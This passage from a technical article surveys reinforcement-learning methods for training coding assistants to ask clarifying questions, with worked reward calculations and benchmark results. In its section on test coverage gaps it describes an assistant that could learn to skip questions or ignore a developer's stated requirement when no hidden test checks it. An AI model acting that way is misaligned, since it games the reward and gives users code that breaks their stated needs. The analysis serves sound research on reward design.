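The problems in these comparisons had full descriptions, so the models had nothing to ask about, and the results may not carry over to conversations. The fractional reward may do better there, because each answer about `shipping_cost` tells the assistant how to pass a particular group of tests, so a higher score often does mean that the assistant found out more. But an assistant that asks a useful question can still score lower than one that asks nothing. Suppose one assistant asks about the threshold, then guesses wrong on rounding and unknown countries, and scores 0.5. Another asks nothing, gets the threshold wrong but guesses the rest correctly, and scores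 0.6. Comparing just these two conversations would teach the assistant not to ask. Such cases should average out over many conversations, since asking about the threshold raises the expected score from 0.44 to 0.76, but they slow learning.

### Putting a price on questions

Neither reward accounts for the developer's time. The value of a question as defined above is never negative, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and submit the program it would have written anyway. So under a pure test reward, even the empty-basket question, with its gain of 0.01, is worth asking. An assistant that asks four useful questions and then five pointless ones scores the same as one that stops after four.

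Training doesn't always lead to more questions. In the *InfoPO* experiments, conversations became steadily shorter under a competing method called UserRL. The reward provides no reason to stop asking, so whether the assistant stops depends on other things, such as its habits before training or a tendency to make mistakes in long conversations.

The direct remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for each of the $n$ questions, so the assistant receives $R(y) - \lambda n$. A penalty of 0.05 means the designer would accept a 5-point drop in the expected test reward to save the developer one question. The table shows the expected rewards when the assistant asks its questions in the best order.

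| Requirements asked about | All-or-nothing | After costs | Fractional | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Threshold | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| + rounding | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| + unknown country | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.99 | **0.84** |
| + empty basket | 1.00 | **0.80** | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With the all-or-nothing reward, all four questions are worth asking. Once the first three are settled, a 10% risk of guessing wrong about the empty basket is a 10% risk of losing the whole reward. With the fractional reward, the same mistake loses only the credit for one test out of ten, so the assistant should stop after three questions.

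Raising the penalty per question also affects the two rewards differently. Under the fractional reward, questions drop out one at a time, at penalties of 0.01, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.32. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the empty-basket question drops out at 0.10, and the best number of questions then stays at three until the penalty reaches 0.282, when it falls to zero. At a penalty of 0.25, no single question is worth asking alone, since even the threshold question gains only 0.216. Yet asking three brings 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, compared with 0.054 for asking none. An assistant that learns by trial and error could easily miss this, because its first attempts at asking one question would score worse than asking none.

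Penalties for asking can also discourage useful questions while the assistant is still a weak programmer. Suppose it writes bug-free code only 15% of the time, even when it knows every requirement, and any bug means a reward of 0. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, asking three questions earns an expected reward of 0.15 × 0.90 − 0.15 = −0.015, while asking nothing earns 0.008. The assistant does best by asking nothing, although the same questions would be well worth asking later in training. A success rate this low is plausible, since Qwen2.5-7B solved only 14.0% of the ColBench tasks before training. One fix would be to subtract the penalty only when the code passes, for a reward of $1 - \lambda n$ on success and 0 on failure. Asking all four questions would then earn 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, well above 0.008.

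A turn limit is a cruder substitute. If the developer answers only two questions, an assistant that wastes one has only one left to ask about the threshold or the rounding rule. But a limit has no effect until the assistant reaches it, and ColBench's ten rounds leave room for many pointless questions about a function like `shipping_cost`.

M R and colleagues didn't penalize questions in their reward either. In one version they fixed the number of questions, and in another they trained the assistant with a simulated user who could lose patience at any point. In principle, an impatient user gives the assistant a reason to ask the most valuable question first. If the shipping developer leaves after one answer, an assistant that asked about the threshold first has a 0.27 chance of passing, compared with 0.06 for one that asked about the empty basket first. But the experiment didn't show this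 benefit. With impatient simulated users and a fixed number of questions, the assistant trained on impatient users recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, and the one trained on patient users recovered 69.1%.

What counts as one question also matters. In the same simulated tests, trained assistants wrote questions 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's when both had the same number of questions to ask. If each message carries a penalty, an assistant could put all four shipping questions into one message and be penalized only once, even though the developer would have to write just as much.

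Other researchers instead reward the assistant directly for asking questions. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), each incomplete request comes with a list of what is missing. At any turn before the last, the assistant gets −2.0 for answering instead of asking, −0.8 for a question that targets nothing on the list, 0.8 for one that targets at least one item and 1.0 for one that covers them all. This discourages pointless questions, but it would also penalise an assistant for sensibly guessing that an empty basket costs nothing to ship. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), whose tasks don't involve programming, keeps a reward for the final answer and adds a bonus for clarifying ambiguous requests and a score for how much each reply helps to predict the correct answer. Rewarding questions directly doesn't necessarily lead to more of them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that their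 trained model matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions.

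## Giving credit to single turns for a result known only at the end

Suppose an assistant asks about the free-shipping threshold, the rounding rule and unknown countries, guesses the empty basket correctly, and then writes `total > 50` instead of `total >= 50`. The code wrongly charges shipping on a 50-euro basket, so the all-or-nothing reward is 0, the same as for an assistant that asked nothing and guessed badly. The fractional reward has the same problem. All four threshold tests include a 50-euro basket, so the careful assistant scores 0.6, the same as if it had guessed the threshold wrong.

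Credit assignment means working out which turns of a conversation caused the final result. The standard measure for a single turn is its advantage, which Zhou and colleagues define as the difference between two expected rewards:

$$A_t = Q_t - V_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the expected final reward before the assistant chooses its message at turn $t$, and $Q_t$ is the expected final reward after it sends that message. A message has a positive advantage if it leads to a higher expected final reward than the assistant's usual behaviour at that point would.

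If the assistant's usual behaviour is to stop asking and write the code, the all-or-nothing chances from the shipping example give these advantages:

| Turn | Chance of passing before | Chance after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the threshold | 0.054 | 0.27 | +0.216 |
| Asks about rounding | 0.27 | 0.54 | +0.27 |
| Asks about unknown countries | 0.54 | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| Submits code with `>` | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |

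The four advantages add up to −0.054, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting chance of 0.054. Training on them would encourage the three questions and discourage the slip. In a real conversation, though, the intermediate chances are unknown. The tests give only the final 0, so a training method has to either estimate how to divide it among the turns or leave it undivided.

### Learning from whole conversations

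Zhou and colleagues compared three methods on ColBench. They first recorded 15,000 conversations between Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant and Llama 3.1 70B as the developer. All three methods train only on these records, because collecting conversations with real people would be expensive.

Rejection fine-tuning is the simplest of them. The trainer discards every conversation whose code failed and trains the assistant to imitate its own messages in the rest. If the model succeeded about as often on the training tasks as on the test tasks (22.4%), around 3,400 of the 15,000 conversations were kept. Every message in a kept conversation counts equally, whether it was a useful question, a pointless one or a lucky guess. About one in twenty of the shipping conversations in which the assistant asked no questions would pass, and the assistant would learn to imitate those too. It would learn nothing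 from the conversation with three good questions, which would be discarded because one missing character made the code fail.

The method raised the success rate from 22.4% to 28.2%, but Zhou and colleagues found that it often taught the model to memorise solutions to the training tasks. The results also depend on which model produced the conversations. When they trained the larger Llama 3.1 70B on the same conversations from the 8B model, its success rate fell from 35.0% to 31.9%, probably because it was learning to copy a weaker assistant.

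Multi-turn DPO also learns from failures. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other, and here the outputs are two conversations about the same task with different rewards. Written for whole conversations, the standard DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t^+ \mid o_t^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^+ \mid o_t^+)} - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t^- \mid o_t^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^- \mid o_t^-)}\right)$$

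The plus sign marks the better conversation and the minus sign the worse one. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the assistant from before training, $\beta$ is a constant (0.1 in these experiments), and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the assistant raises the probability of the better conversation and lowers that of the worse one, relative to the frozen copy.

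This raised the success rate to 34.4%, but the method still treats each conversation as a single unit. Suppose that in the better conversation the assistant asks only about the threshold and guesses the rest correctly, and that the worse one is the conversation with three questions and a slip. Training on this pair teaches the assistant not to ask about rounding and unknown countries. Useful questions appear more often in successful conversations than in failed ones, so these errors should partly cancel over many pairs, but the assistant needs more data than it would if each turn were credited separately.

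### A critic that has the reference solution

SWEET-RL, the third method, trains a separate model to score single messages. This model, the critic, starts as a copy of the assistant, but its input also contains the reference solution. It exists only during training, so the assistant never needs the solution itself. The critic's score for a message is

$$A_\theta(o_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}$$

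where $a_t^l$ is the $l$-th token of the message, $L$ is the number of tokens, $\pi_\theta$ is the critic and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its frozen starting version. A message scores well if training has made it more probable, per token, for a model that can read the solution.

Training then has two stages. In the first, the critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one with a higher reward than the other, by minimising

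$$\mathcal{J}_A(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(S^+ - S^-)\big)$$

where $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sums of the critic's scores for all messages in the better and the worse conversation. This is the Bradley–Terry objective, named after a 1952 model of paired comparisons in which the difference between two scores determines the probability that one side wins. If the messages of the better conversation have scores that add up to 1.2 (after multiplying by $\beta$) and those of the worse one to −0.2, the critic gives the better one a probability of $\sigma(1.4) = 0.80$ and the loss is 0.22. With the totals swapped, the loss would be 1.62.

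Adding up the scores makes sense because true advantages add up to the final reward minus the starting value, as in the table above. Both conversations start from the same task, so the starting values cancel and only the difference in reward remains. (This assumes that the developer always gives the same reply to the same message, which is only roughly true of a language model.)

The critic can't learn from a single pair which turn made the difference, because only the totals enter the objective. It has to learn this from many tasks, and the reference solution makes that much easier. The line `if total >= 50` shows that a question about the threshold matters, while a question about currency symbols is irrelevant to the solution.

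In the second stage, the critic trains the assistant:

1. At each turn of a recorded conversation, the assistant writes 16 candidate messages.
2. The critic scores all 16 and ranks them.
3. The trainer picks one at random from the top half as the better message and one at random from the bottom half as the worse one.
4. The assistant learns from the pair with the DPO loss above, except that each sum now contains a single message.

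For example, after the developer has given the threshold, some of the 16 candidates might ask about rounding, some might ask about the empty basket, and some might be finished code. A good critic would rank the rounding question near the top, whether or not the recorded conversation later ended in a slip.

A critic can use the solution to score turns even though the assistant doesn't know it. If the assistant submits code with a threshold of 50 euros without asking, the critic should score that turn highly for a developer who wants 50 and badly for one who wants 100. Zhou and colleagues prove that, averaged over all the developers who might have sent the request, the critic's true advantages push the assistant in the same direction as advantages computed without the solution.

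But the proof is for policy-gradient training, where the size of each advantage matters. SWEET-RL uses only the ranking, which can favour guessing. Suppose the assistant has settled everything except the empty basket. If it submits code immediately, its guess is right in nine tasks out of ten, but in the tenth it loses the whole reward. Asking first wins every time but takes one more turn. A ranking could put guessing first in the nine tasks where the guess is right, even though asking gives the higher expected reward.

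These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 test tasks, from March 2025:

| Training | Tasks solved | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None, writes code immediately | 6.9% | 11.8% |
| None, with conversation | 22.4% | 34.2% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 28.2% | 40.9% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4% | 48.0% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 56.8% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference solution | 31.2% | 44.0% |
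| SWEET-RL, critic with a separate numerical output | 36.2% | 45.3% |
| SWEET-RL, no division by $L$ | 3.6% | 4.2% |

In conversation, the small model trained with SWEET-RL solved 40.4% of tasks, the same as GPT-4o and more than o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model of the time, which solved 30.3%. With 1,000 tasks, chance would typically shift the difference between two methods by about 2 points, so the 6-point lead over multi-turn DPO is probably real. The lead was smaller with Llama 3.1 70B, which solved 45.6% with SWEET-RL and 41.8% with multi-turn DPO. SWEET-RL also needs more data than multi-turn DPO, and did worse with only 3,000 training samples.

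Most of the benefit seems to come from the reference solution. Without it, the success rate was 31.2%, lower than multi-turn DPO reached with no critic, apparently because the critic had to guess what the developer wanted.

Without the division by $L$, the assistant's messages kept getting shorter until training collapsed. One likely cause is that a sum of slightly negative numbers is higher when there are fewer of them. For example, a 10-token message averaging −0.02 per token sums to −0.2, while a 40-token message averaging −0.01 sums to −0.4, so the shorter message scores higher even though it is worse per token.

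Zhou and colleagues also tried other critics. They used Llama 3.1 8B, without further training, as a judge to compare the candidates, with the reference solution in its prompt, and found that length and formatting easily skewed its judgments. They also trained a critic to predict the chance of success directly. In one example, it gave a 97% chance to a confusingly worded message on the second of ten turns, while SWEET-RL's critic ranked higher a question about whether the returned list could contain duplicates, which mattered for that task.

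### GRPO and groups with equal results

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, needs no critic. It came out of work on mathematical reasoning in 2024, and for conversations it works as follows. For each task, the current assistant holds a group of $G$ separate conversations with the simulated developer. Conversation $i$ ends with reward $R_i$, and its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

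where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of every token the assistant wrote in conversations with positive advantages and lowers it in the others. Limits on each update keep the model from changing too fast, and a penalty keeps it close to its starting version.

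Suppose one of five shipping conversations passes and four fail. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the successful conversation gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. If the conversation with three good questions is one of the failures, each of those questions gets −0.5, the same as every turn in a failed conversation where the assistant asked nothing.

GRPO can work quite well despite this. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, it raised the share of hidden tests that Qwen3-8B passed on Python tasks from 34.0% to 48.9%. The reward was that share minus a very small penalty for the user's effort. But both before and after training, the assistant stopped after its first program, so it never used the developer's reply to repair a program that failed a test.

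If all conversations in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the assistant learns nothing from the task. *InfoPO* reports that early in training, with five conversations per task, this happened in 31.3% of ColBench groups for Qwen2.5-7B and 34.5% for Qwen3-4B. On τ²-bench, a set of long customer-service tasks, the figures were 76.3% and 81.2%.

The ColBench figures are lower than an all-or-nothing reward would produce at the start of training. Qwen2.5-7B solved 14.0% of tasks before training, and at that rate five conversations would all fail at least 47% of the time. Either the model's success rate had already risen when the researchers counted, or the training reward gave partial credit.

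### Rewarding answers that change the next message

*InfoPO* adds a reward for each question to GRPO, based on how much the developer's reply changed what the assistant did next. It needs neither a critic nor the reference solution. After a conversation ends, the trainer computes how probable the assistant's next message was given the real reply, and then how probable the same message would have been if the reply had been "No information found." The reward for turn $t$ is the average difference per token:

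$$r_t^{\text{info}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, d_t, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})\Big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation up to and including the question, $d_t$ is the developer's reply, $\varnothing$ is the placeholder, and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ are the tokens of the assistant's next message.

Suppose the assistant asks about the threshold, gets the reply "50 euros" and then writes 100 tokens of code. It might write the token "50" with probability 0.98 given the real reply and 0.2 given the placeholder. If the other tokens' probabilities don't change, the reward is $\log(0.98/0.2)/100$, or about 0.016. The reward is small even though the reply makes the code about five times as likely to pass, because it is averaged over 100 tokens and the reply affects only one of them. Training depends on how the reward compares with those of other turns,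 since the trainer subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation to get $A^{\text{info}}$.

This calculation requires two extra passes of the model over existing text, but no further conversation with the developer. It made training take about 1.6 times as long on average.

The combined advantage of a turn is

$$\hat{A} = A^{\text{ext}} + \beta \cdot g \cdot A^{\text{info}}, \qquad g = \sigma\left(-\frac{\sigma_R}{T}\right)$$

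where $A^{\text{ext}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage from the task reward and $g$ is the variance gate. The gate gives the information reward most weight when all conversations in the group end equally well, which is when GRPO has nothing else to learn from. On ColBench the constants were $\beta = 0.3$ and $T = 0.5$.

With five failures, the gate is at its maximum of 0.5. A question whose information reward is two standard deviations above the group's mean then gets an advantage of 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = +0.30, whereas plain GRPO would give it 0. The assistant can therefore learn to ask good questions before it can write code that passes the tests.

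With one success and four failures, the gate falls to 0.31. The same question in a failed conversation gets −0.5 + 0.3 × 0.31 × 2, or about −0.31, so training still discourages it, but less than plain GRPO would. On ColBench, where rewards are between 0 and 1, the gate stays above about 0.27, so the information reward always keeps more than half of its maximum weight. On τ²-bench, where $T$ was 0.05, the gate falls almost to 0 once outcomes differ.

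### How much information a conversation needs

The paper also derives a lower limit on the information that a successful conversation needs. Suppose the developer has one of $M$ equally likely intents and the assistant may pick the wrong one with probability at most $\delta$. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the assistant's messages must then contain at least

$$\log M - h(\delta) - \delta \log(M-1), \qquad h(\delta) = -\delta\log\delta - (1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)$$

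of information about the intent. For 16 intents and a 10% error rate, this is 2.773 − 0.325 − 0.271 = 2.18 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Being right every time would take the full 2.77 nats.

*InfoPO* concludes that the information rewards in a successful conversation must add up to at least this amount on average. That isn't true in general, because each reward measures only the effect on the next message. Suppose the 16 intents combine four thresholds with four rounding rules, and the assistant always asks about the threshold, then about rounding, and then writes correct code. The assistant asks about rounding whatever the threshold reply is, so that reply's information reward is 0. The rounding reply's reward is $\log 4 = 1.39$ nats, so the total is half the theorem's minimum.

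The same gap affects training. An assistant that collects several answers before writing any code may get little information reward for the early answers, even though the code depends on them. The theorem also compares the real reply with an average over all possible replies, while training compares it with a fixed placeholder, so the training reward only approximates the quantity in the proof.

The information reward also doesn't check whether a reply is true. If the simulated developer invents a fee for unknown countries and the assistant writes it into the code, the assistant's question earns a high information reward, and only the hidden tests can correct this.

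### Results with the information reward

The experiments compared InfoPO with UserRL, RAGEN and Search-R1, three other ways of training assistants through multi-turn conversations. GPT-4o-mini simulated the developer. The table gives the share of ColBench tasks solved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 15.3% |
| UserRL | 32.7% | 34.2% |
| RAGEN | 34.8% | 36.1% |
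| Search-R1 | 35.2% | 35.5% |
| InfoPO | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| InfoPO with fixed weight instead of the gate | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| InfoPO without normalised information rewards | 29.8% | 39.5% |

Both small models did slightly better than GPT-4.1, which solved 40.3% without special training. The figures aren't comparable with those for SWEET-RL, because the assistants started from different models and talked to different simulated developers.

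The researchers also trained with the information reward alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published table lists 34.2% of tasks solved and 28.5% of tests passed, which is impossible because solving a task requires passing all its tests. The two numbers are probably swapped, since Qwen3-4B solved 28.5% of tasks and passed 34.5% of tests. If so, the information reward alone roughly doubled the success rate of both models, and the test reward accounts for the rest of the gain.

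During training on ColBench, the number of turns first rose and later fell, while the assistant's messages became steadily shorter. *InfoPO* describes this as exploring first and consolidating afterward. On UserGym, a separate set of conversational games and tasks, the highest information rewards gradually moved to the first few turns, so the assistant was learning to ask early. On τ²-bench, where the untrained assistant's conversations were very long, both the number of turns and the message length fell from the start.

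A reward for informative replies might teach an assistant to ask vague questions, as happened in experiments by Deng and colleagues when the customer was forthcoming. The researchers checked the 10% of turns with the highest information rewards. With the gate, 58.8% of these turns asked for a specific missing detail and 12.4% were generic openers such as "Could you tell me more?" Without the gate, the shares were 32.3% and 31.2%, and conversations averaged 13.5 turns instead of 10.4. The missing details included phone numbers and order numbers, so the check probably used customer-service tasks and is weak evidence about programming.

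Finally, the researchers replaced the simulated developer after training. The average of the two ColBench scores (tasks solved and tests passed) was 48.0% with the original GPT-4o-mini, 48.3% with an improved prompt and 50.2% with GPT-4.1, so the assistant had not simply learned the habits of one model. But a curt or confused developer would have been a harder test, because both replacements were meant to be more reliable than the original. The improved prompt also told the developer to volunteer relevant information when the assistant was doing well.

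### Learning from the developer's reaction

The developer's reply can also help assign credit more directly. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user attaches a hidden label to each message it sends. The label is +1 when the user confirms something, closes the conversation or reveals requested information. It is −1 when the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes its mind, and 0 when the reply is vague. The trainer compares these values at the same turn across the conversations in a group, then adds the result, weighted by 0.5, to the GRPO advantage of the turn just before the reply.

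In the shipping example, the assistant would get +1 for a question about the threshold as soon as the developer answered it, whatever happened to the code later. It would get the same reward for a question about the empty basket or about a detail that no test checks. If the developer changed its mind about the price, the assistant would get −1 for something it may not have caused.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on customer-service tasks, not programming. Average success over nine sets of tasks rose from 34.7% with plain GRPO to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Telecom support improved most. When the researchers randomised the signs of the labels for the smaller model, the telecom gain disappeared, so the gain depended on the content of the reactions and not just on the extra variation between turns.

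*Collaborative Theory of Mind* trains the assistant to predict the simulated user's reply. The assistant writes a draft, predicts the reply, and privately revises the draft if it expects a complaint. Training compares each prediction with the actual reply, so the assistant can learn from every draft even if the final code fails. To keep the predictions from overwhelming the test reward, training limits their part of each update to half the size of the GRPO part.

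On the Python tasks, this assistant passed 51.1% of the tests, compared with 47.0% for one that drafted and revised in the same way but wasn't trained on predictions. With standard errors of about 3 points, the difference could be due to chance. It was larger when both assistants were trained without a penalty for user effort, at 54.4% against 48.1%. When the first program failed at least one test, the assistant's score eventually reached 46.2% with prediction training and 40.5% without it.

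### Playing out the rest of the conversation

The most direct way to measure the effect of a message is to continue the conversation from that point several times and see how it turns out. In *CollabLLM*, Wu and colleagues do this with a simulated user. For each candidate message, they sample three continuations of up to two further turns, score each resulting conversation, and average the scores. The score for programming is

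$$R^* = \text{pass rate} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}, 1) + \text{interactivity}$$

The pass rate comes from the unit tests, the middle term penalises text that the user has to read or write, and a language model rates interactivity between 0 and 1.

One of their examples shows why the continuations help. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply writes the code immediately, but converts everything to lower case and drops common words without asking. The other asks what the user wants. If the tests score only the immediate reply, both get 0, because the first reply's code is wrong and the second contains no code. When the reward includes two further turns, the reply that asks scores clearly higher, because the user's answers lead to correct code.

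Two turns may be too few for a task with several hidden requirements. An assistant that still needs answers about the threshold, rounding and unknown countries might not write the code before the continuation stops, so its first question would get no credit from the tests. Three samples also give a noisy estimate. With an all-or-nothing test score, asking about the threshold raises the chance of passing by 0.216, but a comparison using three samples for each option would have a typical error of about 0.29. Scoring by the fraction of tests passed reduces the noise, and training averages over many messages, but each estimate takes a lot of computation because the simulated user has to take part in every continuation.

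The tests also influenced this reward less than one would expect from the formula. For programming, $\lambda$ was 0.0005, so 2,000 tokens lowered the reward by a full point, as much as failing every test instead of passing them all. The untrained model used 1,590 tokens per conversation, which lowered its reward by about 0.8, while its pass rate added less than 0.1.

Wu and colleagues used the averaged scores to choose good replies for imitation, to build pairs for DPO, and to reward replies in further training with new simulated conversations. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on BigCodeBench-Chat, their conversational version of an existing set of Python tasks. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method from which GRPO developed.

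| Training | Pass rate | Tokens | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 1,590 | 22.0 |
| None, with a prompt to ask questions | 11.0% | 1,510 | 33.7 |
| Imitation of the best replies | 11.7% | 1,350 | 42.0 |
| DPO on prepared conversations | 12.3% | 1,350 | 46.7 |
| DPO with new conversations | 13.0% | 1,310 | 52.0 |
| PPO with new conversations | 14.0% | 1,350 | 40.7 |

The pass rate rose by at most 3 points over prompting alone, while interactivity rose by up to 18. These results are consistent with a reward in which a judge's rating of the conversation could easily outweigh the tests.

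The tendency to ask for clarification carried over to other tasks. Wu and colleagues trained a model with DPO on new programming conversations, then tested it on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the untrained model. But it also asked more often when the question was clear, answering only 72.3% of clear questions directly, down from 90.4%.

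*CollabLLM* includes a study in which 201 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with an untrained, a prompted or a trained assistant. Their satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant, and they spent 10.4% less time than with the untrained one. The study didn't test whether the training helps people who need code. One participant praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of", and another complained that it asked for information they had already given.

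## Requirements that no test checks, and the code that results

A coverage gap is a requirement that no hidden test checks. Code that gets such a requirement wrong scores as well as code that gets it right, so the assistant earns no extra reward by asking the simulated developer about it. Methods for assigning credit cannot fix this, because they can only divide the reward that the tests supply.

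### A question worth nothing

Take the two unknown-country tests out of the `shipping_cost` suite. The developer still wants an error for a country without a rate, and will still say so if the assistant asks. The other eight tests check the threshold, the rounding rule and the empty basket. With the all-or-nothing reward and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the expected results are:

| Requirements asked about | Test reward | After costs | Chance that all four behaviours are right |
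|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.054 |
| Threshold | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| + rounding | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| + empty basket | 1.00 | **0.85** | 0.60 |
| + unknown country | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The best policy asks three questions and passes every test, but it gives the developer all four behaviours with a probability of only 0.60, because it guesses what to do about unknown countries. With all ten tests and the same penalty, the best policy asks all four questions and the developer gets all four behaviours. Both policies score 1.00 on their tests, so the score doesn't distinguish them.

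If no test depends on the answer, every program has the same expected reward whatever the developer replies. The same program is then best before and after the answer, so the value of the question is 0. (The question could still be worth something if the reply happened to mention the threshold too.)

The fractional reward does slightly worse here. Asking about the empty basket would raise the expected share of tests passed by 0.0125, which is less than the penalty, so the assistant stops after two questions. The developer then gets all four behaviours with probability 0.54.

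If each question carries a penalty, training removes questions that don't help the code pass the tests, and under GRPO even a tiny penalty is enough. Suppose the assistant has mastered the rest of the task and asks about unknown countries in half of a group's conversations. All the conversations pass, with rewards of 0.80 with the question and 0.85 without it. The mean is 0.825 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are −1 with the question and +1 without it. A penalty of 0.001 instead of 0.05 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

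The assistant also has no reason to follow a developer's answer that no test checks. It could ask about unknown countries, hear that the function should raise an error, and still write `RATES.get(country, 0)`, which makes shipping to those countries free. It would receive the same reward as for code that raises the error.

Rewards that don't come from tests can keep the assistant asking about requirements that no test checks. The information reward in *InfoPO* favours questions whose answers change the assistant's next message, and an answer about unknown countries would often do that. But the reward would equally favour a question about what to call a variable.

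### Random and systematic gaps

The harm from a gap depends on whether the assistant can predict it. Suppose a share $g$ of training tasks has no test for invalid input, such as an unknown country, and nothing in the request shows which tasks those are. For an assistant that already knows the other three answers, the question is worth

$$0.4 \times (1 - g)$$

because an unasked guess is wrong 40% of the time, and the mistake matters only if a test checks it. With a penalty of 0.05, asking pays as long as $g$ is below 0.875. Even if three tasks in four had the gap, the best policy would be to ask every time, including on tasks where no test rewards it. The empty-basket question is worth only $0.1 \times (1 - g)$, so it drops out once half the tasks lack a test for it.

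If the gap is systematic, $g$ is 1 for a whole class of requirements. An assistant trained on tasks that never test error handling learns that asking about errors never raises its reward, and it may well not ask real developers about them either. A gap can also correlate with something visible in the request. If the tests check errors only when the description mentions validation, the assistant can learn to ask about errors only in those tasks.

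No study seems to have measured which kind of gap is more common in conversational tasks. ColBench probably has some systematic gaps, because the same model writes each function and its tests. If it overlooks a case in the function, the tests are likely to miss that case too. SWE-bench takes its tests from pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a project, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that such tests are written to validate one specific change.

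### Covered lines and covered requirements

Programmers often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Line coverage reveals only some missing tests. Without the unknown-country tests, the line of the reference solution that raises the error would never run, and a coverage tool would flag it. But if the empty-basket test were missing instead, coverage would stay at 100%, because the solution has no line that runs only for an empty basket.

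A test can also run a line without checking what it does. Shipping for a 20-euro basket to France comes to exactly 1.60 euros, so a test with that basket runs the rounding line but passes whether the code rounds up, down or to the nearest cent. With a basket of 20.05 euros, rounding up gives 1.61 and the other two rules give 1.60.

Requirement coverage is the useful measure for training an assistant to ask questions. A test suite covers a requirement if at least one test fails whenever the code gets that requirement wrong and everything else right.

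In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show how much the two measures can differ. They had GPT-5 write additional tests for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, then ran them on leading agents' patches (code changes) that had passed the original tests. They counted a task as strengthened if the new tests rejected at least one of those patches.

1. A first round of generated tests strengthened 190 tasks.
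2. The researchers then worked out which lines of code the official fix affects, and had the model write tests for any that still never ran. This raised the total to 198.
3. Finally, the model wrote mutants, which are plausible but wrong versions of the official fix that pass the original tests. Three models voted on whether each mutant was relevant and really wrong, and the model wrote new tests to reject the ones that still got through. The total rose to 251.

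Covering more lines therefore added 8 tasks, while the mutants added 53.

One example comes from Django, a web framework. The task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The official fix first converts the password to text, because the receiving function accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. With that test as the reward, an assistant would have gained nothing by asking the developer whether the password could be a number.

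### How often tests accept wrong code

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) requires a test suite to accept the reference solution and reject plausible wrong programs. ColBench's filter checks only that the reference solution passes. Doubts about whether test suites reject wrong programs go back at least to the EvalPlus project in 2023. According to Yu and colleagues, EvalPlus showed how weak the tests in HumanEval and a similar set of exercises were by adding 80 times as many.

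Competition problems allow a more exact check, because official judges can determine whether a program is right. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the official verdicts with those of two sets of generated tests. One was TACO, an older collection whose test inputs a language model wrote directly. The other was the paper's own set, HardTests, for which a model also wrote programs that produce test inputs, including inputs designed to break specific wrong solutions. For each set, the table gives the share of passing programs that were wrong, averaged over four levels of difficulty.

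| Who wrote the programs | TACO tests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 7% |
| People | 19% | 21% |

The stronger tests helped with programs by all three models, but not with programs by people. Programs counted as "wrong" include those that use a correct method but run too slowly for the official judge, a fault more common in the models' programs than in people's.

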